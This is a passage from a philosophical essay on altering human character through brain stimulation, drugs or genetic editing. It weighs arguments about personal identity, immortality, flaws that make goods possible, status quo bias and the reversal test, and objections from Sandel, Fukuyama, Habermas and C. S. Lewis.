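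A milder case fits the research better. In 2014, Mariska Mantione and colleagues described a patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder who had preferred the Rolling Stones but developed a passion for Johnny Cash after doctors switched on his stimulator. He lost that passion whenever the device was off. In the pill study, participants rated the loss of a taste for rock music at only 29.3%, so few people would think the change in his taste had made him a different man.

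Researchers disagree about how often deep brain stimulation changes personality in ways that matter. In a 2006 paper, Michael Schüpbach and colleagues reported on interviews with 29 patients with Parkinson's disease. Many had trouble with their marriages, their work or their sense of who they were, even though their movement had improved. By contrast, some patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder have said the treatment made them feel more like themselves. In 2018 Frederic Gilbert and colleagues reviewed more than 1,500 articles and concluded that ethicists had built a large debate on very little first-hand evidence, much of it from single cases. They did not rule out such changes, and they called for better ways to measure them.

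Gilbert and colleagues' criticism is persuasive, because a striking case can be cited hundreds of times even if such cases are rare. Counting the cases accurately would also be difficult, because Parkinson's disease itself can change a person's character, as can the drugs for it, which sometimes cause compulsive gambling. Doctors usually reduce the dose after surgery, which makes it harder to tell what caused a change. A wife may notice a change that her husband does not, or she may notice only that he now goes out alone after depending on her for everything.

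### Whose approval counts

The Dutch doctors had to decide whether their patient should make the choice with his stimulator on or off. They turned it off, judged him competent in that state, and let him choose. He chose to have it on, although this meant living in a psychiatric hospital instead of a nursing home.

Asking him with the device off kept the treatment from influencing his judgement of it. When a treatment does influence that judgement, patients' satisfaction afterwards may reveal very little about whether it went well. Suppose a treatment is equally likely to go well or badly, and that it leaves 95% of patients pleased when it goes well and 90% pleased when it goes badly. A patient's approval then raises the probability that it went well only from 50% to about 51%. If doctors could instead ask patients in a state that the treatment did not influence, and the figures were 90% and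 20%, approval would raise that probability to about 82%. Weighing Marta's new values against her old ones raises the same problem, but here doctors can sometimes check by turning the device off.

The patient's judgment is distorted in other ways when the device is off. A man who cannot get out of bed may accept almost anything to walk, and he may not remember clearly what he was like when he was manic. If Daniel's treatment were permanent, he could not return to his untreated state to judge it.

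In the Brains Blog's *Neuroethics Symposium on Tobia's "Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics"*, Jennifer Rowe wonders whether people would be more likely to see Gage as the same person if he consciously embraced his new character. They might, and on Schechtman's view a change does have a better claim to be someone's own if he can fit it into his life story. But a man who embraces his new cruelty does not make it acceptable to anyone else, and we can't conclude anything from his acceptance if a treatment caused it along with the cruelty.

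Another suggestion is to let the earlier person decide, as Parfit's young Russian wanted. Doctors do something like this when they follow an advance directive, in which people state how they wish to be treated if they lose the ability to decide. Someone might object that a directive has no authority over a patient who has become a different person. The Brains Blog's account of the symposium includes the reply that directives would then never apply, because they exist for people who are no longer themselves. This is a good reply, and the objection is even easier to answer if the patient is numerically the same person. Tobia's follow-up paper, *Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics*, presents an experiment suggesting that whether a change is for better or worse also affects people's judgements in neuroethics. That is a reason for caution, since a family that disliked how a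 patient had changed might too quickly dismiss the old instructions or the new wishes.

Neither the earlier nor the later person should have complete control, because each knows something the other does not. Before treatment, Daniel can judge it without its influence, so nobody should change his character without his informed consent if he is able to give it. He should consent knowing that he will probably see the treatment differently afterwards. After treatment, only he knows what living with it is like. If he understands his situation and wants to stop, his doctors need a very strong reason to continue, and the disappointment the earlier Daniel would have felt is not enough.

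Daniel's later approval deserves less trust than a later refusal would if the treatment tends to produce contentment, and more if it tends to produce suspicion or despair. For a first trial, a reversible dose would therefore be better than a permanent one, with a date agreed in advance for stopping it and asking him again. His wife and children cannot say which Daniel is the real one, but they could be asked whether he had stopped shouting.

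## Whether a good human life depends on limits and flaws

Suppose Daniel's treatment goes as well as it possibly could. He wanted it beforehand and is glad of it afterwards, his children have stopped flinching, and everyone agrees that he is the same man. An old friend might still think that something worth having went with the temper, because Daniel used to be the only person in the office who would stand up to a bully. People say similar things about much larger changes, such as ending ageing or removing the need to struggle. Their reasoning usually has this form:

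1. Some goods exist only because people have a certain limit or flaw.
2. If people removed the limit or flaw, they would lose those goods.
3. Whatever took their place would not make up for the loss.
4. Therefore, people have a reason to keep the limit or flaw.

To know whether anything makes up for losing a good that depends on a limit or flaw, we have to consider the harm the limit or flaw does as well as what it makes possible. We also have to ask whether the good needs the present limit or only some limit. In *And All Shall Be Changed*, Bierson imagines an "infinitillionaire", who could never be generous with money because no gift would be a sacrifice. Generosity with money therefore requires that people have a finite amount of it, but not that anyone be poor.

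### A life without end

In Karel Čapek's play *The Makropulos Case*, Elina Makropulos drinks an elixir that keeps her at the same age for 300 years. By the end of that time, she finds life so dull and empty that she refuses another dose and dies. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams argued that her decision was reasonable and that anyone who lived long enough would end up in her position.

Williams distinguished between conditional and categorical desires. People have conditional desires, such as the desire for water, only because they are going to be alive anyway. Categorical desires give them a reason to be alive, as when a father wants to see his children grow up or a novelist wants to finish a book. Pereira and Timmerman (2020), in *The (un)desirability of immortality*, reconstruct Williams's argument, which runs roughly as follows:

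1. Given enough time, people will satisfy or lose interest in every categorical desire they have.
2. They will then either become intolerably bored or acquire completely different categorical desires.
3. If they are intolerably bored, they have no reason to go on living.
4. If they will have completely different desires, they have no reason now to want that future.
5. Therefore, nobody now has a reason to live beyond that point.

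Several philosophers reply to the first premise by pointing to desires that nobody could finish satisfying. Someone who wants to read every novel will never catch up, because people keep writing them, and the pursuit of justice may be just as endless. Shelly Kagan answers that a desire can fade without being satisfied, since after a billion great paintings the next one would be new but no longer exciting.

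Kagan's answer depends on whether pleasures recover between repetitions. If a pleasure is worth 10 points the first time and loses half its value with each repetition, an endless series is worth only 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = 20 points. If it recovers fully, the total has no upper limit. John Martin Fischer, one of Williams's main critics, thinks that many pleasures do recover. Reaching the top of Everest may be self-exhausting, meaning that people want to do it only once or a few times. But a favourite song is repeatable if people hear enough other music in between, even though they get sick of it on a loop.

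This is convincing for the next few centuries, though nobody knows whether it would hold for ever. Christopher Belshaw adds that a twentieth performance of *Hamlet* bores people partly because they remember the other nineteen. If so, forgetting would help make an endless life bearable, and people who want to live for ever may not want perfect memory too. Roy Perrett finds the idea of an endless life with forgetting "nauseating", because people who kept forgetting their progress would never make lasting progress.

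Thaddeus Metz questions the link between boredom and having no reason to live. He argues that Mother Teresa's life would still have had a point even if she had been bored every moment she spent with the poor. That may be true of a few lives, but it does little to make immortality appealing.

Williams's claim about completely different desires is harder to defend, though an imaginary cure described by Jeff McMahan shows that it has some initial appeal. The cure would give a 20-year-old with five years to live about sixty more happy years, but it would radically change her personality. She would hate the sports she now likes, lose touch with her closest friends and make plans that would seem bizarre to her today. Pereira and Timmerman expect most people to hesitate or refuse.

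However, the cure works abruptly, while in a long life new projects begin before old ones end. Sophie-Grace Chappell compares these projects to the overlapping threads in a rope. Marya Schechtman replies that people can lose themselves slowly as well as quickly. Few would want to become political extremists, even gradually, but that is a reason to avoid only some futures.

David Benatar makes a stronger objection, which is that small children grow into adults with completely different categorical desires. A boy who dreams only of playing professional football would find it strange to learn that he will become a philosopher, but he still has good reason to grow up. If a change that large is acceptable between the ages of 6 and 36, defenders of Williams need to explain why it is not between 36 and 336.

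Gorman thinks that even the best version of Williams's argument supports only the weaker claim that, although some people with special psychological features might enjoy an immortal life, nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. That would be a good reason to refuse irreversible immortality, since losing the bet would mean endless boredom. But Elina could stop taking the elixir, which makes the bet much safer. Williams's argument therefore mainly supports being able to end an immortal life. It gives almost no support to keeping the present human lifespan, because a person who would be bored at 340 could still have a reason to live to 200.

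### Courage, love and the risk of loss

In Homer's *Odyssey*, the goddess Calypso offers to make Odysseus immortal if he stays with her. He admits that she is better-looking than his wife, Penelope, but, as Public Discourse (2020) notes, he still chooses Penelope, his home and his own death. Martha Nussbaum discusses his choice in her 1990 essay "Transcending Humanity" and argues that much of what people value in human love and virtue belongs to a life with limits, and that they would lose it if they became gods.

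The story is weak evidence because Calypso has been keeping Odysseus on her island against his will, and her offer of immortality includes neither his family nor his home. If she had offered to make him, Penelope and their son immortal together on Ithaca, he might well have accepted.

Nussbaum also has an argument that doesn't depend on Odysseus, which Bierson finds in both "Transcending Humanity" and her later book *The Therapy of Desire*. She says that courage is a way of acting in the face of death. Moderation controls appetites that could make people ill and eventually kill them. Justice is urgent because people need food and other resources to live. The Greek gods cannot die, so they have at most a pale imitation of courage, and their relationships are optional and playful.

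Fischer (1999), in *Contribution on Martha Nussbaum's The Therapy of Desire*, replies that courage needs risk but not death. An immortal could still face horrible pain, disfigurement, financial ruin or separation from the people they love. Parents would still have to protect their children from injury, and a failed marriage could cause misery for much longer than it does now. This seems right, and leaves Nussbaum with the narrower claim that courage needs something to lose.

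Bierson points out that someone can be brave without ever facing danger, if they would do the right thing in a dangerous situation. So even perfectly safe gods could have courage, but Bierson doubts that they would have any reason to want it. Calling them cowards would be like criticising a modern professor for being bad at hunting with a spear.

Nussbaum has a better case about love. She finds "beauty in the willingness to love someone in the face of love's instability" (quoted in First Things' *Moral Luck and the Fragility of the Good Life*). If a man took a drug that let him enjoy his wife's company as much as ever but feel nothing if she died or left him, many people would doubt that he still loved her. Caring about someone seems to include being open to hurt on their account, so grief is more than an unfortunate side effect of love.

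Love requires that people be able to grieve, not that they grieve often. Two centuries ago, parents commonly lost young children. Most parents in rich countries no longer do, and there is little reason to think they love their children less. Making loss rarer is therefore very different from making people unable to grieve.

Nussbaum wants people to overcome some of their current limits. *Judaism and Theology in Martha Nussbaum's Ethics* (2003) describes the transcendence she defends as internal, meaning that people can surpass themselves within a human life but should not try to escape from it. Curing diseases fits that ideal. It is less clear what her view implies if each generation lived ten years longer than the last, because no single increase would look like an escape.

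### Wolf's moral saints

*Moral Saints* (Wolf, 1982) comes closer to defending faults of character than defenses of mortality or grief do, since no one can be blamed for being mortal or for grieving. Wolf defines a moral saint as someone whose every action is as morally good as possible, and is glad not to be one. The saint might be a Loving Saint, who finds happiness in the happiness of others, or a Rational Saint, who wants the same things as everyone else but gives them up out of duty.

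A saint who spends every free hour feeding the hungry or raising money for Oxfam has no time to read Victorian novels, play the oboe or improve a backhand. Other good qualities conflict with sainthood more directly. Sarcasm requires some resignation to human failings, while a saint should keep looking for the best in everyone. Wolf suspects that a saint could not in good conscience laugh at a Marx Brothers film.

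People admire Olympic swimmers for giving up most of life's other pleasures, but Wolf thinks their devotion differs from a moral saint's. A swimmer simply wants to swim more than she wants other things, while the desire to be as good as possible demotes every other desire. When a Loving Saint cheerfully cancels a fishing trip, Wolf wonders whether he ever really loved fishing. A Rational Saint who longs to go but never does may be suffering from self-hatred.

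In *Saints*, Adams (1984) replies that real saints are not like this. St Francis was eccentric, Gandhi offended many people, and Albert Schweitzer kept a piano at his mission in Africa and played it even before he realised that the skill would help him raise money. Adams thinks Wolf wrongly assumes that the best possible person would make every act as good as possible. Wolf could answer that these people were not moral saints as she defines them, and Adams concedes that they were not. Still, his examples show that people can be extraordinarily good without becoming bland.

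Wolf's argument also supports human flaws less than her examples might suggest. The saint lacks wit, taste, skill and strong interests, which Wolf calls nonmoral virtues. She warns that people who reject sainthood merely because it would spoil their fun may "glorify features of ourselves that ought to be condemned". Curing Daniel's temper would not turn him into a saint, and he could still pursue interests such as playing the oboe.

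Even the conflict over time comes from limits. The saint has to choose between playing the oboe and feeding the hungry because days are short and many people are hungry. With less hunger or more time, the saint could do both, so here a limit prevents people from having two goods together.

Sarcasm is a harder case, because it would have few targets without vanity and hypocrisy. Adams has a useful answer to cases like this. He admires Edvard Munch's paintings, but he would not want to have such things to express, or wish that on anyone he cared about. People can value what someone made out of misery without having a reason to preserve the misery. Similarly, they can love satire and still hope that politicians become more honest.

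### Effort and achievement

The philosopher Nicholas Agar makes a similar argument about human abilities in *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014). He accepts moderate enhancement, which improves abilities to levels within or close to what humans can already reach. He objects to radical enhancement, which would take them far beyond those levels. Greater ability usually produces better results, but Agar thinks that past a certain point the activity itself becomes less valuable to the person doing it.

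An amateur who struggled through a marathon in four hours can imagine something of what it takes a champion to run one in two. The amateur could hardly imagine what it would be like to finish in twenty minutes on engineered legs. The runner who did so might also be unable to connect that run with the races she used to run, and those races may be why she cared about running.

The obvious reply is that she could now struggle to finish in nineteen minutes. Fischer gives a light-hearted example about his own profession. If philosophers lived forever, getting one paper into a leading journal might seem less impressive, but they could aim to do it regularly, and they would face more competitors and endless opportunities for rejection. Effort depends on how hard a task is relative to a person's ability, so greater ability removes effort only if people run out of harder things to attempt.

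Agar can answer that achievements on the new scale would mean nothing to people as they are now. That may be a good reason for an adult runner to refuse the legs, but it is a poor reason to think that someone who grew up with them would have a worse life. Children can't appreciate most adult achievements either, and that doesn't make adult lives worse. Agar's strongest point may be that amateurs and champions can now run the same race and understand each other's efforts, and might lose that if only some of them had the legs.

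If the worry is about effort, however, the line between moderate and radical enhancement is in the wrong place. A pill that taught people to play the violin as well as a good amateur would keep them within the normal human range, but it would remove all the practice. A drug that doubled the best human memory might leave a historian working as hard as ever on much bigger questions. To protect achievement, people would have to consider both how much a change improves their abilities and whether it does the work for them.

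### Goods that need a limit and virtues that need an occasion

Generosity involves giving something up, so it requires finite resources. Forgiveness requires a wrong to forgive, and cruelty leads to many wrongs. But nobody would make a man cruel so that his sister could forgive him. Bierson gives firefighting as an example of a skill that is valuable only because things go wrong, and a town without fires has no reason to start them so that its firefighters can use their skill.

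We can therefore ask whether it would make sense to introduce the bad thing where it didn't already exist. Parents with unlimited money might sensibly limit their daughter's allowance so that she has to give something up to buy her friends gifts, but they would not hire a bully so that she could practise forgiveness.

The eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler accepted this result for compassion. Bierson quotes him as expecting that in heaven compassion "will happily be lost, as there will be no objects to exercise it upon". The loss would also be smaller than it sounds, since Daniel's sister could remain a forgiving person after he stopped wronging her, just as a person can remain brave in a safe town.

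Acts of forgiveness might be valuable in themselves, not only as a way of repairing damage. Bierson allows for this kind of value with a comparison to Bach's concertos, which would not matter if no creature could hear but are not merely a means to something else. Forgiveness could likewise be valuable for its own sake even though it depends on wrongdoing. Unlike a concert, however, forgiveness requires a victim, and its value would rarely be great enough to justify the injury.

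Bierson, writing as a Christian, proposes that virtues would still have value in a perfect world because people would need them to enjoy it. Temperance, for example, would be necessary for enjoying any pleasure for eternity. Readers who don't believe in heaven can use the same idea, because Fischer's repeatable pleasures last only if people space them out. Someone with no self-control would play a favourite song until they hated it.

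Daniel's courage with bullies involves both kinds of dependence. The bullies only give him an occasion to show it, and the office would be better without them. But his anger at injustice is useful in itself, and the drug that halved all his anger would weaken it along with his rages. That would be a reason to keep his whole temper only if no treatment could reduce the rages without weakening his anger at injustice, and if the bullies did more harm than Daniel did.

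### Keeping what is already valuable

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen argued in "Rescuing Conservatism", an essay published in 2011 after his death, that when something valuable exists, people have a reason to keep it even if they could replace it with something better. The arguments so far rest on an assumption he rejected, that people should keep something only if its replacement would be worse. Cohen was a socialist, and his conservatism had little to do with party politics.

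Suppose a town could replace its medieval church with a slightly finer building. Someone who cared only about the total amount of value would do it. On Cohen's view, that person values only the amount of beauty in the church, not the church itself. Cohen also described a more personal kind of attachment, to an eraser he had used for most of his career. He did not want a better one. Both kinds of attachment give reasons to keep what exists, but a large enough improvement could still justify replacing it.

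If Cohen is right, people who want to keep a human limit have to show that they are protecting something valuable, but they don't have to prove that life without the limit would be worse. Cohen did not want to conserve injustice, because it has no value of this kind, and neither does cruelty. His view therefore doesn't directly support keeping bad traits, however old or familiar.

The conservative view may indirectly support keeping some bad traits, because valuable things can contain them. Restorers who clean a painting keep the painting, so a conservative has no reason to object to the loss of the dirt. But if the dirt were all that held the paint in place, cleaning would destroy the picture, and the restorers should stop. Removing Daniel's temper would be much more like ordinary cleaning, because he would survive with most of his memories, loyalties and plans. He might lose some relationships,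 such as a friendship built on furious arguments about football. He and his friend would have reason to regret that, but his children would have a stronger reason to be relieved by the change.

Cohen's argument is also weaker when applied to people who do not exist yet. Parents who choose to have a child without envy are not destroying an existing child who has it. Over several generations, such choices could end traditions that depend on rivalry. A conservative could object to that, but the objection would be to losing the traditions, not the envy.

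### Why this much aggression?

People also prefer things as they are for worse reasons than Cohen's. In 1989 the economist Jack Knetsch gave some students a coffee mug and others a bar of chocolate, then let them swap for the other item. About nine in ten in each group kept what they had. Because the items were assigned by chance, only about half the students would have started with the one they preferred, so many must have kept one they would not have chosen. Psychologists call this tendency to stick with what we have status quo bias.

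In "The Reversal Test" (2006), Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to detect status quo bias. Someone who thinks that increasing a trait would be bad, and that decreasing it would be bad too, should explain why the present level is better than the levels on either side of it. If they can't, status quo bias is a likely explanation for at least one of their judgments.

Bostrom and Ord mainly discuss intelligence, but the test applies equally well to aggression. Suppose average aggression is 60 on a scale from 0 to 100. A woman who opposes a safe treatment that would reduce it to 50 would probably be horrified by one that raised it to 70. So she must think 60 is better than both. Genes, upbringing, alcohol and law all affect the level, but none of them is designed to produce the best overall result, so it would be surprising if they happened to do so. The test shows that she needs to explain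 why 60 is better, though it doesn't prove that 50 is.

Their double reversal test goes further by adding a change that people would want to prevent. Suppose a pollutant in the water supply will raise aggression by 10 points. The government offsets it with a harmless treatment that permanently lowers aggression by the same amount. Years later, the pollutant disappears.

| Stage | Effect of the pollutant | Effect of the treatment | Average aggression |
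|---|---|---|---|
| Before the pollution | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Pollution without treatment | +10 | 0 | 70 |
| Pollution with treatment | +10 | −10 | 60 |
| After the water clears | 0 | −10 | 50 |

Before the water clears, the government could prepare a second treatment to make people more aggressive again and keep the average at 60. Most people would probably think this was mad. But if they would rather let aggression fall to 50 than keep it at 60, they seem to have a reason to want the first treatment even if nobody had polluted the water.

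One way to defend the present level is to say that evolution fitted it to human life. Bostrom and Ord answer that circumstances have changed since our ancestors' time, and that natural selection favours reproduction and not well-being. A standard model of animal conflict, which grew out of work by the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price, illustrates the second point. Animals in the model compete in pairs for food worth 4 points. "Doves" share it and get 2 each. A "hawk" takes all 4 from a dove. When two hawks meet, they fight, and each has an equal chance of winning 4 or suffering an injury that costs 10, which averages −3. If *p* is the proportion of hawks, the average results are:

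Hawk = −3*p* + 4(1 − *p*)

Dove = 2(1 − *p*)

The two are equal when *p* is 0.4, and natural selection will tend to keep the population there. Every animal then averages 1.2 points, although all of them would get 2 if there were no hawks. So evolution can maintain a level of aggression that is bad for everyone. But a single hawk among doves would get 4 points every time, so a society that made most of its members gentler would need protection from those who refused the treatment.

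People could also oppose both changes without bias because police forces, sports, schools and workplaces have adapted to current levels of aggression, and a sudden shift in either direction would disrupt them. But most of this disruption would happen once, while a reduction in violence could benefit every later generation, so it is a better argument for changing slowly than for never changing. It also complicates the double reversal test, since people might reject the second treatment only to avoid the trouble of administering it. It would be fairer to ask whether people would want to restore the old level if doing so were free and safe.

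Risk is a more serious reason for caution. Nobody knows what else would change if aggression fell sharply, and people might lose ambition or the will to resist a tyrant. But leaving aggression alone has risks too, including familiar ones such as murder and war. Uncertainty is a much stronger reason to avoid large, irreversible changes than to avoid a small trial with volunteers like Daniel.

Jacob Nebel gives a different reply in "Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value" (2015). He argues that a preference for the status quo is sometimes rational, partly because, as Cohen thought, it can be reasonable to favour valuable things that already exist. If so, someone can oppose both increasing and reducing aggression without believing the present level is best. They may want to keep something that either change would destroy.

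This answers the general charge of bias well, but it is hard to apply to aggression. Nobody cherishes an average of 60, so a conservative would have to name valuable things that depend on it, such as boxing or a fierce style of political debate, and show that they would not survive at 50. Under the double reversal test, the conservative must then say whether they would make people more aggressive to save boxing after the water cleared. They could consistently refuse, since someone who would never demolish a church need not do everything possible to stop one from falling down. But if they refuse because more people would get hurt at 60 than at 50, that also counts in favour of the original treatment.

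## Objections from nature as a gift and from power over others

If doctors treated a baby named Hannah so that she would never feel envy, she might grow up happy, ambitious and well liked. Even if she lost nothing of value along with the envy, some people would object to the treatment for reasons that her happiness would not answer. They might think that her parents should have accepted her as she was born, or that her parents and doctors should not have decided what sort of person she would be when she could neither agree nor refuse.

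### Sandel on gifts and mastery

The political philosopher Michael Sandel gave the best-known argument for accepting children as they come in *The Case against Perfection*, an essay of 2004 that he expanded into a book in 2007. Sandel does not think that genetic design robs children of a choice, since no child chooses their genes. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody's talents and character are entirely their own work.
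2. People who appreciate this are humbler, more generous to the unlucky, and readier to love a child who turns out differently from what they hoped.
3. Enhancement expresses and encourages a drive to master human nature, which weakens that appreciation.
4. Therefore, people have a strong reason not to pursue enhancement, even if it is safe and available to everyone.

Sandel borrows the phrase "openness to the unbidden" from the theologian William F. May to describe the willingness to welcome what one did not choose. Parents also have to help their children improve, so they need to balance acceptance with ambition. Critics point out that pushy parents already shape their children with tutors and coaches. Sandel agrees, and concludes that people should worry more about such parents.

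Sandel uses insurance to explain generosity. If 100 people each have a 1% chance of an illness that costs £50,000 to treat, they can share the risk for £500 each. If a test reveals which of them will fall ill, those who will stay healthy no longer have a selfish reason to pay. He fears that sympathy for unsuccessful people would shrink similarly if talent came to look like a choice. Parents would also be held responsible for more. If Hannah's untreated brother sulked about a friend's bicycle, the neighbours might ask why his parents had not taken him to the same clinic.

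The philosopher Allen Buchanan objects to the third premise. People who want to improve one thing do not necessarily want to control everything, and Hannah's parents may only have wanted to spare her one kind of misery. Sandel accepts medicine because it restores normal functioning, and he admits that diseases are not gifts to cherish. The limit he draws therefore depends on what is normal rather than what is given, and envy is normal.

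The argument works better as a criticism of motives. One couple might choose Hannah's treatment because they pitied an envious grandmother, and another because they wanted a child who would impress their friends. Sandel's criticism is right about the second couple, but a law could hardly tell the two apart. His worry about generosity is a prediction, and governments could respond to it without banning anything, for example by making health insurance compulsory.

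### Factor X and equal rights

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama is more worried about rights than attitudes. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), he argues roughly as follows:

1. People differ in strength, intelligence and virtue, but all of them deserve a basic, equal respect.
2. They must therefore share some quality that matters more than these differences, which he calls Factor X.
3. Factor X is not reason, language, emotion or moral choice alone. It is the whole that these form in a human being, and it depends on the genes typical of the species.
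4. Biotechnology could change that whole in some people and not in others.
5. Therefore, biotechnology could destroy the basis of equal rights.

Fukuyama thinks that flaws are part of this whole. In his view, people who never felt jealousy would never feel love either, and people without aggression could not defend themselves. If he is right, Hannah's doctors took a serious risk. But traits cannot all be so tightly connected, or natural selection could hardly have changed one without ruining the others. Whether love needs jealousy is a question for research, and the answer may differ for envy or cruelty.

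The third premise is harder to defend. If Factor X is membership of the human species, which depends on descent, then Hannah has it and so will her children. If it is the full set of typical human capacities, some people already lack part of it, and Fukuyama doesn't want to deny them equal respect.

Buchanan grounds human rights in the capacity to respond to reasons and be accountable to others, and thinks they need not rest on human nature. He treats this capacity as a threshold, so enhanced people would have no more rights than anyone else who reaches it. Similarly, a driver who scores 95 on the test gets the same licence as one who scores 80, and a driver who scores 200 doesn't take anyone else's licence away. However, newborn babies and some people with severe cognitive disabilities don't reach the threshold, so anyone who adopts this view needs another explanation of why they matter,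 whereas Fukuyama at least tries to cover everyone with one explanation.

Fukuyama could still be right that enhanced people would treat everyone else as inferior, whatever philosophers told them about thresholds. People already treat others as inferior on much weaker grounds. In Vaes's experiments, participants linked humanness more closely to the traits of their fellow nationals than to those of immigrants. This risk is a good reason to protect equal rights in law and to make any enhancement widely available, but it doesn't show that those rights depend on leaving the genome alone.

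### A gift with a giver

Sandel's view of human abilities as gifts doesn't require belief in God, but Christian teaching holds that God gives them. *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026) is the fullest recent statement of the Christian view. Pope Leo XIV approved its publication by the International Theological Commission, a group of theologians who advise the Vatican.

The Commission holds that God gives people their dignity, so nobody earns or constructs it. The gift is also a task, since each person has to make a life out of a particular body, family and history. The Commission compares this to sewing a suit that fits rather than wearing a ready-made uniform. It rejects both the idea that people can invent themselves from nothing and the idea that they should simply fill the roles others expect of them.

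The Commission holds that humans are the only creatures on Earth who know that they are finite, and it describes four ways of facing this. A person might decide that nothing exists beyond their short life, spend their savings on schemes to live for ever, come to terms with ageing as best they can, or live with both their limits and their longing for more, and hope that God will fulfil that longing. The Commission recommends the last. It sees transhumanism as an attempt to escape finitude, and calls the transhumanist hope of technological immortality naive and arrogant.

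It considers the desire to go beyond the present human condition part of human nature and doesn't condemn it. It distinguishes surpassing oneself through union with God from replacing humanity with something else. It also welcomes better diagnosis and disease prevention. For enhancement, it asks people to balance what is technically possible against what is "humanly sensible", which leaves most hard cases unresolved.

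Christians regard cruelty as sin, and the Commission believes that God wants to heal it, so the Commission has no reason to regret the end of Daniel's rages. It objects mainly to treating human limits themselves, including dependence and a vulnerable body, as flaws. It suspects that people who start out resenting human life as it is are more likely to be escaping reality than improving it, but adds that this is no argument against fighting unjust conditions.

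The limits a gift places on its owner depend partly on what the giver wanted. If a violin maker builds an instrument for her nephew, he can replace a broken string without asking her. Sawing it up for firewood would be an insult, and altering its tone might go against what she wanted. If unsure, he could ask her. Believers can't settle such cases by examining the human body, because not everything in it reflects what God wants. The Commission itself says that God does not directly will congenital disabilities as such. The fact that people are born with a trait is therefore not enough to show that God intends it, and believers need some other guide, such as scripture or the teaching of the Church.

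### What "natural" can justify

Buchanan's most general reply to all these arguments is that human nature includes the bad as well as the good. Contempt for outsiders may be as natural as love for one's children. He compares evolution to a morally blind tinkerer, rather than the master engineer people sometimes picture, whose finished work it would be foolish to disturb. He accepts that human nature limits what morality can sensibly demand, but he denies that changing it is wrong in itself.

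The philosopher Tim Lewens comes to a similar conclusion from biology. In "Human Nature: The Very Idea" (2012), he argues that the only biologically respectable idea of human nature is a very permissive one, which covers whatever dispositions the species reliably has. Human nature in this sense has changed many times, and the idea gives no guidance on whether to change it again. Being natural also doesn't make something valuable. Natural things can be good or bad, like breastfeeding and smallpox, and so can artificial things, like spectacles and nerve gas.

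These replies succeed against anyone who thinks that being natural is a reason to keep a trait. They are much weaker against the Commission, which bases its idea of human nature on theology rather than biology. It believes that an immortal soul gives each body its form and that Christ shows what a complete human life is. Facts about genes can't refute those beliefs or give anyone who doesn't hold them a reason to accept them.

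A reader who shares these religious beliefs has a reason to refuse changes that go against what God intends, if they can find out what that is. They also have a reason to think that nobody needs improving to be worth loving. Readers without religious beliefs can accept the second point too. Most parents love a baby before they know what she will be good at, and they have reason to dread a society in which children have to meet a specification to be welcome. But secular readers don't have the first reason, because to them calling a trait a gift means only that nobody earned it, and people are usually free to improve what they didn't earn, as a farmer may drain a field he inherited.

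### Habermas on designers and designed

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas wanted an objection that did not depend on religion or on the value of nature. His argument in *The Future of Human Nature*, first published in German in 2001, is about relations between people:

1. Free and equal people must be able to see themselves as the authors of their own lives.
2. A person whose parents chose her traits finds somebody else's intentions built into her body, where she cannot argue with them.
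3. The relation can never be reversed, because she will never be in a position to design her designers.
4. Therefore, designing people undermines their freedom and equality, unless the designers can safely presume that the person would consent.

The exception covers preventing terrible diseases, which Habermas thinks practically anyone would want to avoid, but not instilling a taste for music or a competitive streak.

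Upbringing is also one-sided at first, but Habermas thinks that children can eventually challenge it. A girl whose mother wants her to be a pianist can refuse to practise. At thirty she can decide that her mother was living through her, and understanding this can free her from some of her mother's influence. If her mother had chosen her genes instead, she could not undo that choice by refusing to practise or by understanding her mother's motives.

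Upbringing and genetic design differ less sharply than Habermas suggests. Young children have no say in their first language, and neglect in infancy can leave effects that no later insight removes. Genes also leave more freedom than he implies, since a girl with perfect pitch can still choose a career outside music. And a child whose parents leave her genes to chance has no say in them either.

In reply to the last point, Habermas says that chance has no intentions. That is true, but it is unclear how much it matters. Two sisters might have equally powerful voices, one by luck and the other because their father wanted an opera singer and had her genes altered. If he nags both to sing, both have the same complaint. If he leaves both alone, the designed sister may never feel that anyone else is the author of her life. The father's pressure seems to cause most of the harm, and he could apply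 it without altering anyone's genes.

Still, nobody can challenge a designer's power at the time it is used, which is a reason to limit what designers may use it for. An edit that strengthened a child's immune system would help her in almost any life she chose, whereas one that made her devout or docile would influence which life she chose. That makes the second edit much harder to justify by what she might later want.

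### Lewis on the power of one generation over the next

C. S. Lewis, the literary scholar and Christian writer, raised a similar worry on a larger scale in *The Abolition of Man*, a set of lectures from 1943. He argued that what people call humanity's power over nature is really "a power exercised by some men over other men with Nature as its instrument". Those who own aeroplanes and radio stations can withhold them from others or use them against others. A generation that controls breeding and education also has power over its descendants, because it decides what they will be like.

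Lewis thought that if one generation ever gained full control over human character, everyone born afterwards would have less power than their ancestors, because they would be what that generation had made them. This contradicts the common assumption that each generation will be more powerful than the last. Even within the dominant generation, the power would belong to a small group of planners, whom Lewis called Conditioners.

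Lewis accepted some shaping of children. He compared traditional teachers to grown birds teaching young ones to fly, because the teachers passed on a morality that they also had to obey. The Conditioners are more like poultry keepers. Because they decide which values other people will have, Lewis thought they could no longer treat any values as binding on themselves and would have only their own impulses to act on. Since nature produced those impulses, humanity's final conquest of nature would leave humanity under nature's control.

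This last part of the argument is doubtful. A doctor who wants to cure cruelty may believe that cruelty is wrong and hold herself to that belief as strictly as a schoolteacher would. Lewis also imagines a single group with a technology whose effects cannot be reversed. If thousands of clinics and millions of parents made different choices, nobody would have the power he describes, and later generations would probably have better tools for undoing the results.

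But they would use those tools only if they wanted to. People who inherit poor eyesight because of an ancestor's mistake will want to correct it, but those who inherit obedience may see no reason to change it. Lewis's argument is therefore much stronger against changing people's values than against changing their eyesight.

| Way of forming a child | Who decides | How the child can resist | What descendants inherit |
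|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary upbringing | Parents, teachers and friends, who often disagree | By arguing, disobeying or leaving home | Customs that they can revise |
| Parents edit an embryo | The parents, from what a clinic offers | Mainly by choosing what to do with the trait | The edited genes, mixed with other people's |
| One programme edits everyone | Whoever runs the programme | The same, but without unedited people to compare themselves with | The edited genes, and a society that may approve of them |

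### Editing out psychopathy

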